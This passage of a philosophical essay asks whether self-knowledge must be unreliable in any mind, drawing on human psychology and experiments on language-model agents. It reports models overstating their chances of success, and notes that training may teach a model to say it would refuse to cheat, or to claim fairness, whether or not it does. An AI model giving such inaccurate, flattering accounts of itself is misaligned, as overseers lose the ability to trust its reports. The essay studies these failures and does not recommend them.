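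Feedback helped less than it should have. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Each model could see its earlier attempts and results, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more contracts and made more money, mainly because they became more cautious rather than better at picking the right contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Flattering memories may have helped keep the shop managers overconfident, but they can't explain the models' errors, because each model had access to its complete record.

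Progress through a task didn't reliably make self-assessments more accurate either. Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on longer programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues report that some AI agents predicted success 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates. This may have led them to evidence of failure that an ordinary review missed, much as connecting past delays to a current plan made students' deadlines more realistic.

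More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on tasks in a computer terminal before starting them.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate on the easier set, in percentage points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Overestimate on the harder set, in percentage points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their performance fell. Moore and Healy's participants also overestimated their scores more on hard quizzes. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and drawings in which models' confidence judgements were typically at least as accurate as people's.

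### Do people and models err for the same reason?

Language models learned to talk about themselves partly from human writing, so they may repeat human errors without sharing the original causes. A model's claim to have read a poem aloud almost certainly arose this way. Models are therefore poor independent evidence about why people confabulate.

Flattering predictions about harmful behaviour may come more from the later training. If people prefer assistants that refuse to lie or cheat, training on their preferences could teach a model to say that it would refuse, whether or not it reliably does. That would explain the answers of 0 per cent without assuming that the model is protecting its opinion of itself, but nobody has yet shown that this is the cause.

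There is better evidence that later training affects self-reports in general. Lindsey compared standard Claude models with versions that had the same initial training but whose later training was meant to stop them refusing requests. Some of those versions often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, which the standard models almost never did. Models with only the initial training also made many false claims, and none of them reported an injected thought more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

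The experiments on people's memory for selfish acts found a motive by varying whether participants felt responsible. Researchers could similarly separate the possible causes in models by varying their training. They could train one model on text that leaves out people's explanations of their own behaviour, and reward different self-descriptions when training another. If the first model still invented plausible reasons for its answers, imitating people's explanations could not be the only cause.

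## Would any mind be unreliable about itself?

People and language models both give reasons that played no part in their answers, and both predict that they will behave better than they do. The argument that any mind would do the same has three premises.

1. People often infer what caused their choices instead of observing it.
2. People tend to rate themselves too favourably.
3. Both faults come from features that any complex agent would share. The part that reports is not the part that decides, the agent's model of itself is smaller than the agent, and the way others receive its reports shapes what it says.

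This supposedly implies that self-knowledge is unreliable in any cognitive architecture. Architecture here means the fixed organisation of a mind: its parts, what information each part can get from the others, and how the mind produces reports.

The first premise holds for influences that people would never think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings. It is more doubtful for deliberate choices, since people choosing homes reported how much weight they gave each factor more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of whatever "the conscious self" makes them do, though this doesn't settle how much of their behaviour it causes. Inference is also not a fault when the evidence is good.

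The second premise is true on average, especially for moral traits, but people underrate themselves at hard tasks such as juggling. A favourable bias can also coexist with a perfect ranking, as it did in the Leeds office.

Even without these exceptions, both premises would be about one species. The third has to extend the argument to every other mind.

### Does complexity make a mind wrong about itself?

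Most complex agents probably do have separate parts for deciding and reporting, but many measuring instruments are accurate despite being separate from what they measure. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, describe a range of possible links between a mental state and a system's representation of it. At one end, the state directly causes the representation, as heat makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. At the other, many steps intervene, as they do between the weather and the temperature on a phone's screen, which can still be accurate. Separation causes errors only when something along the way loses or distorts information, as surgery did for P.S., whose speaking hemisphere received no information about the snow the other had seen.

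A small self-model has to leave things out, but it doesn't have to get anything wrong. Suppose an agent consists of ten switches, each on or off, and describes itself on a display of three lights. The switches have 1,024 possible settings and the lights only eight, so the agent can't give each of its states a different description. But it can use one light to show whether its fourth switch is on, and be right every time. Philosophers distinguish omniscience about one's own mind, which means knowing every state one is in, from infallibility, which means never being mistaken about those states, and a small self-model rules out only omniscience.

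An agent makes errors when it answers questions about things its model of itself leaves out, as the shoppers did when they denied the effect of position.

Other people's reactions can push a self-report in any direction. People who compare forecasts with results reward accuracy, while people who admire modesty may reward false modesty. The human bias towards flattering self-reports may also depend on motives that other agents lack, such as wanting to think well of oneself.

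A better general argument starts from the fact that no mind can detect every tiny change in itself. Timothy Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she feels warm only at noon. At one moment she barely feels cold, and correctly believes that she feels cold. A moment later she might no longer feel cold, but the change would be too slight for her to notice. Williamson argues that her earlier belief was therefore too close to error to count as knowledge. Any mind that can miss small changes in itself would have such moments. But the argument threatens only borderline cases, a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Keith DeRose. If someone who is freezing were very slightly warmer, she would still be right to think that she felt cold.

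### Reading one's own mind like someone else's

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own beliefs, desires and decisions by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other people's minds. He compares four accounts and defends the only one that doesn't allow people to introspect such attitudes. If he is right that people can't observe their own decisions, that would support the claim that the reporting part of a mind is cut off from the deciding part.

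He exempts sensations and mental images, including inner speech, which he thinks people can recognise without interpreting them. Suppose the words "I'll apply" run through Elena's mind. She is directly aware of the words, but she has to interpret them to tell whether they are a decision, a wish or a line she is trying out, much as a friend would if she said them aloud.

This theory can explain why people are sometimes more accurate than outsiders about their own choices. Participants choosing between homes could notice their own feelings and inner speech, which no observer could see. On this view, they had better evidence than the observers but interpreted it in the same way.

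The main objection is that confabulation shows only that people sometimes interpret themselves. They might observe their attitudes directly when they can and interpret them when they can't. Carruthers has answered that people who confabulate feel as if they are just reporting what they find, so a feeling of direct access is no evidence that they have it. His point about the feeling is fair, but it doesn't show that direct access never happens. Similarly, the brain fills in each eye's blind spot so smoothly that people don't notice it, but they still see what is around it.

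Even if Carruthers is right about people, his theory describes only one architecture. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a "minimal mind" that perceives, believes and wants things, and lives among similar minds, but can't introspect. They then ask what an engineer could add. The engineer could, for example, let it apply its social perception to itself, which is roughly how Carruthers thinks people work, or let it read its own beliefs directly. Some reasoning programs already do a simple version of the latter by recording a contradiction when they find that they have stored both a statement and its negation.

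*Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* points out that researchers who study only people can at best develop a theory of human introspection. Someone who had studied only human eyes might have concluded that no animal can see infrared, but snakes can.

Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control what it is doing. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that this definition is too general. It is indeed broad enough to cover the self-interpretation that Carruthers contrasts with introspection. But a broad definition suits the question here, because the claim that every mind is unreliable about itself covers minds that use any of these processes.

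### Is current experience any safer?

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make large mistakes even about an experience they are calmly examining as it happens. So even if Carruthers is right that people don't have to interpret their sensations, their reports of current experience may still be unreliable.

His clearest example is vision. Most people he asks say they see a wide area, such as a square foot of desk, in clear detail all at once. But eyes pick out fine detail only within the central one or two degrees of vision, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. People can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing in a playing card from the side. The card has to be almost at the centre of their view before they can tell a jack from a queen.

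That test measures eyesight rather than experience, and Schwitzgebel admits that memory and knowledge could fill in detail that the eyes don't supply. However, most people who practise attending to parts of a scene without looking at them decide that their first description was wrong. He suspects that they had looked straight at each object on the desk in turn and concluded that everything was clear at the same time.

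He finds emotions no easier. He sometimes searches his feelings honestly and denies being angry about the dishes, while his wife can see the anger in his face. Thought is harder still. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar spent a week on topics that included whether thinking has a distinctive experience of its own, beyond any images and feelings that come with it. At the end, 17 said it does and eight said it doesn't. If their minds work alike, at least eight of the 25 were wrong about their own experience of thinking.

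Perhaps their minds don't work alike. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe, because people with much the same bodies and behaviour would have to differ in experience as if they belonged to different species. Or perhaps examining an experience changes it, so everyone correctly describes what they find. But then we could learn little from introspection about experiences that nobody is examining.

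Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, object that arguments like Schwitzgebel's may rest on confusing introspection of an experience with introspection of a fact about it. A man might be fully aware of his anger and still misjudge whether it consists entirely of bodily feelings. This distinction could defend his awareness against such arguments, but not his self-report, because a report states a fact.

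An objection that matters more for the general argument is that Schwitzgebel asks hard questions. He considers this, and grants that a family car isn't unreliable just because it overheats at 120 miles an hour. He also accepts that people can hardly go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about a bright colour they are looking straight at. He replies that people seem to reach the easy and the hard reports in the same way, so it would be arbitrary to count only the easy ones. But one method can be reliable for some purposes and not for others, just as a person can read a headline easily and a footnote badly with the same eyes. In *Introspection, What?* (2011), Schwitzgebel argues that introspection is a shifting mixture of many processes, which would make a single verdict on its reliability even harder to defend.

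### Answering by considering the world

Some philosophers think people can find out what they believe without observing themselves. In a book published in 1982, Gareth Evans argued that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if she were asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because people look through the belief to the world. If a friend asks Elena whether she believes the council will renew the charity's grant, she thinks about the council's budget, not about herself.

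Alex Byrne turns this into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The rule is unusually safe because following it gives you a true belief about yourself even when *p* is false. Suppose Elena concludes that the council will renew the grant, and follows the rule. Even if the council doesn't renew it, she was right that she believed it would, because she came to believe it by drawing the conclusion.

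Richard Moran thinks Elena's answer is special for another reason. When she says what she thinks about the grant, she is making up her mind and taking responsibility for fitting her belief to the evidence. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011) explains that Moran is less interested in how people find out what they believe than in their authority over it.

If these philosophers are right, the third premise is wrong about such answers. The same thinking settles both what Elena believes and what she says she believes, so she doesn't need one part of her mind to watch and report on a hidden part that decides. This would be true of any agent that could answer questions about the world and put "I believe that" in front of its conclusions.

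*The Puzzle of Transparency* sets out an obvious gap in Evans's idea. The council's budget is not a fact about Elena's mind, so it is odd that thinking about the budget should tell her what is in her mind. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that Evans did very little to explain why the method produces knowledge, and may not have thought it worked for anything except belief. Byrne's rule partly fills the gap for belief.

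The main objection to Byrne, raised by Gertler, is that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. If Elena had long assumed that the grant was doomed, she learns from looking at the budget again what she thinks now, not what she has been acting on for months. A manager can likewise conclude from good evidence that older applicants work as well as younger ones, sincerely say that he believes it, and go on rejecting them.

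A common objection to Moran is that taking responsibility for a belief doesn't explain how a person knows she has it. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends the rival view that such knowledge rests on empirical grounds. Moran's account also fits only attitudes that people hold for reasons. A person can't decide to have an itch, and she may have a fear of flying that she considers baseless.

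In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Quassim Cassam distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing whether one is generous, what would make one happy or why one wants another child. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, other people can reasonably challenge it, and it is worth having. Cassam thinks that people gain it mostly by inference and that philosophers have neglected it by building their theories around trivial cases.

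The usual objection is that inference has to start somewhere. If Elena infers that she misses banking from how wistful she feels when she passes her old office, she needs to know that she feels wistful. If she inferred that too, she needed to know some further evidence, and so on. This suggests that we know some things about ourselves without inference, but those may include little substantial self-knowledge. Cassam's distinction also shows that the general argument draws too broad a conclusion. The conclusion covers trivial self-knowledge as well, but most of the experiments behind the first two premises tested the substantial kind.

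### Three programs that describe themselves

Suppose the charity is choosing between three programs for sorting tenants' repair requests.

The logging program follows written rules. It gives a request five points for no heating, three for a child under five and two for a leak, and marks any request with six or more points as urgent. It also records each rule it applies. When Elena asks why a request with no heating and a leak was urgent, the program prints the two rules and the total of seven.

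The first premise fails here because the program doesn't infer the cause of its decision. The third fails too, because being separate from the rules and much smaller than the program makes the log incomplete, not false. The log omits why the charity gave heating five points, and it can't record everything. If the program logged every act of logging, it would never finish. Gilbert Ryle raised a similar regress against the idea that people grasp their own mental states directly, since they would have to grasp the act of grasping too. The program avoids the regress by leaving some acts of logging unrecorded.

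By Kammerer and Frankish's definition, the program introspects only if it can use the log to control what it is doing and its decisions count as mental states. A sceptic may also reply that the program is too simple to be a complex agent, which is reasonable because a neural network has no list of written rules to record. But the sceptic then has to explain how much complexity makes errors unavoidable, and why.

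The second program is a neural network that learned from examples to sort requests. The charity trains the network's self-reports against its measured behaviour. Suppose the network misses 30 per cent of urgent requests. Before each one, it estimates its chance of missing it, and training penalises the squared difference between that estimate and the result, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is 0.30 if the estimate is always 0 per cent, and 0.25 if it is always 50 per cent. The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, if the estimate is always the true rate of 30 per cent.

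The second premise is false for this program, because training removes any favourable bias from the reports it covers. Reactions still shape what the program says, but they make it more accurate. People rarely get such training about their own experience, and Schwitzgebel suspects they are so confident about that experience because nobody ever shows them that they are wrong.

The training works only for conduct that the charity measures, so its staff need a way to find the requests the program missed. If the program's behaviour changes later, its reports may go out of date. The program might also have learned its error rate as a number, without examining how it decides. An observer control would help to reveal that, but someone who only wants to know how often the program misses an urgent request can trust the report either way.

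The third program is the same network, except that training rewards whatever self-description the staff like. They like hearing that it treats all tenants fairly, so it learns to say so whether or not it does. The first premise fails again, because the program has only learned what to say and doesn't infer the causes of its decisions at all. The second premise would fail too if the staff preferred humble programs, because the program would then learn to describe itself unfavourably.

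This program's reports about itself are unreliable because of what its training rewarded, which is the only difference between it and the second program. Both start from the same network. Even if the effects of training count as part of the architecture, so that the two programs have different architectures, the second is still a counterexample to the claim that every complex agent must be unreliable about itself.

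Real language models may come close to the third program when they discuss their own consciousness. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such answers through the training of two families of small open models. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used later. This later training didn't give the models a settled way of talking about themselves. When asked to write its own diary, one model described an ordinary human day, but when asked to play a fictional AI, it wrote like an AI in 12 of 25 entries.

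Šekrst argues that a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it claims only if the statement refers to the machine that produced it and depends on the state it describes. The logging program meets both conditions. None of the models in the study met both, so Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and much larger systems may differ.

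### Reliable about what?

Alvin Goldman proposed treating introspection like any other instrument, by asking what it is reliable about and under what conditions. Arguments about self-knowledge often skip this step. A review of Schwitzgebel's later book *Perplexities of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the book leaves the notion of unreliability intuitive. How reliable people's self-reports are depends heavily on the kind of report, and so does what another mind would need to do better.

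| Kind of report | How well people do | What any mind would need |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Well on vivid pain and colours in central view, badly on the edges of vision | A link that carries the state to the report without distorting it |
| Confidence | Often informative, but people are too sure of their estimates | Regular comparison of its confidence with its results |
| Attribute weights | Average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 with the weights that fitted their choices | Access to how it compares options, or a record of past choices |
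| Reasons | Better for noticeable, plausible influences than for hidden ones such as position | A record of everything that affected the choice, including influences it wouldn't count as reasons |
| Traits | Too favourably on average, and friends judge some traits better | Evidence from many situations and a shared standard |
| Future conduct | Predictions carry some information but are often too generous or optimistic | Records of similar occasions, and knowledge of what will happen around it |

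Confidence is the easiest of these to test in other minds, because a researcher can compare it with performance. Suppose two people each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Maya says she is sure of 50 answers, and 45 of those are right, compared with 30 of the other 50. Tom says he is sure of 80, but three-quarters of his answers are right whether he is sure or not. Tom is more confident, but only Maya's confidence helps identify the right answers. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends measures that separate this insight from a general readiness to say "sure", and proposes using them to compare people, animals and artificial systems. The subject doesn't have to speak. Sackur describes tasks that let macaques signal whether they had the impression of seeing something, as distinct from whether they could detect it.

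The sceptic's conclusion comes closest to true for traits and future conduct. A trait is a pattern across many occasions, so no mind can learn it from its current state alone, however well it knows that state. It has to rely on records or inferences, and both can be wrong. Future conduct also depends on events outside the mind. Elena could know her intentions perfectly and still not finish her accounting course because the college cancelled it.

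Some agents can't correctly predict their own behaviour, whatever their architecture. A program that always reads its latest prediction about which of two things it will do, and then does the other, will always predict wrongly. An observer who knew this could still predict the program correctly, as long as she kept her prediction to herself. But few agents work this way, and the example doesn't show whether reports of pain or confidence are reliable.

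### Does the sceptic's case undermine itself?

Much of the evidence against self-reports consists of self-reports, but using it is usually not self-defeating, because psychologists can try to explain why a person said something without assuming that it is true. A court does the same with a false alibi. In the stocking experiment, the only evidence required is that shoppers denied that position affected their choice, and a count of which pairs they chose.

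Other evidence does require some self-reports to be true. Researchers who study choice blindness rely partly on participants to say whether they noticed the switch. Schwitzgebel relies on people who change their minds about the edges of their vision, and someone could object that their first answer was the right one. He replies that this would support his case equally well. The two answers conflict, so at least one of them is wrong, and we can know that without trusting either.

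That reply is sound, but it supports less than Schwitzgebel claims. Disagreement proves that there is some error, but not how much. In the vote on the experience of thinking, 17 of the 25 philosophers could be right. To support his claim that people are "broadly inept", he has to trust one side or find a check that doesn't depend on introspection.

A sceptic who trusted no self-reports could not use people's second thoughts as evidence or find out which reports are least reliable. Goldman points out that researchers can't calibrate introspection without using it. They have to check whether its results agree with one another and with other evidence, such as behaviour. Defenders of introspection face the same difficulty, but it isn't hopeless. An optician uses her own eyes to read the results of an eye test, and she can still discover that a patient needs glasses.

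The sceptic can also be wrong about herself and still be right about people in general. If a psychologist says that experiments convinced her that people confabulate, she may be mistaken about what convinced her. Perhaps she believes it because she admired her supervisor, who already thought so, but that would not make the experiments weaker evidence.
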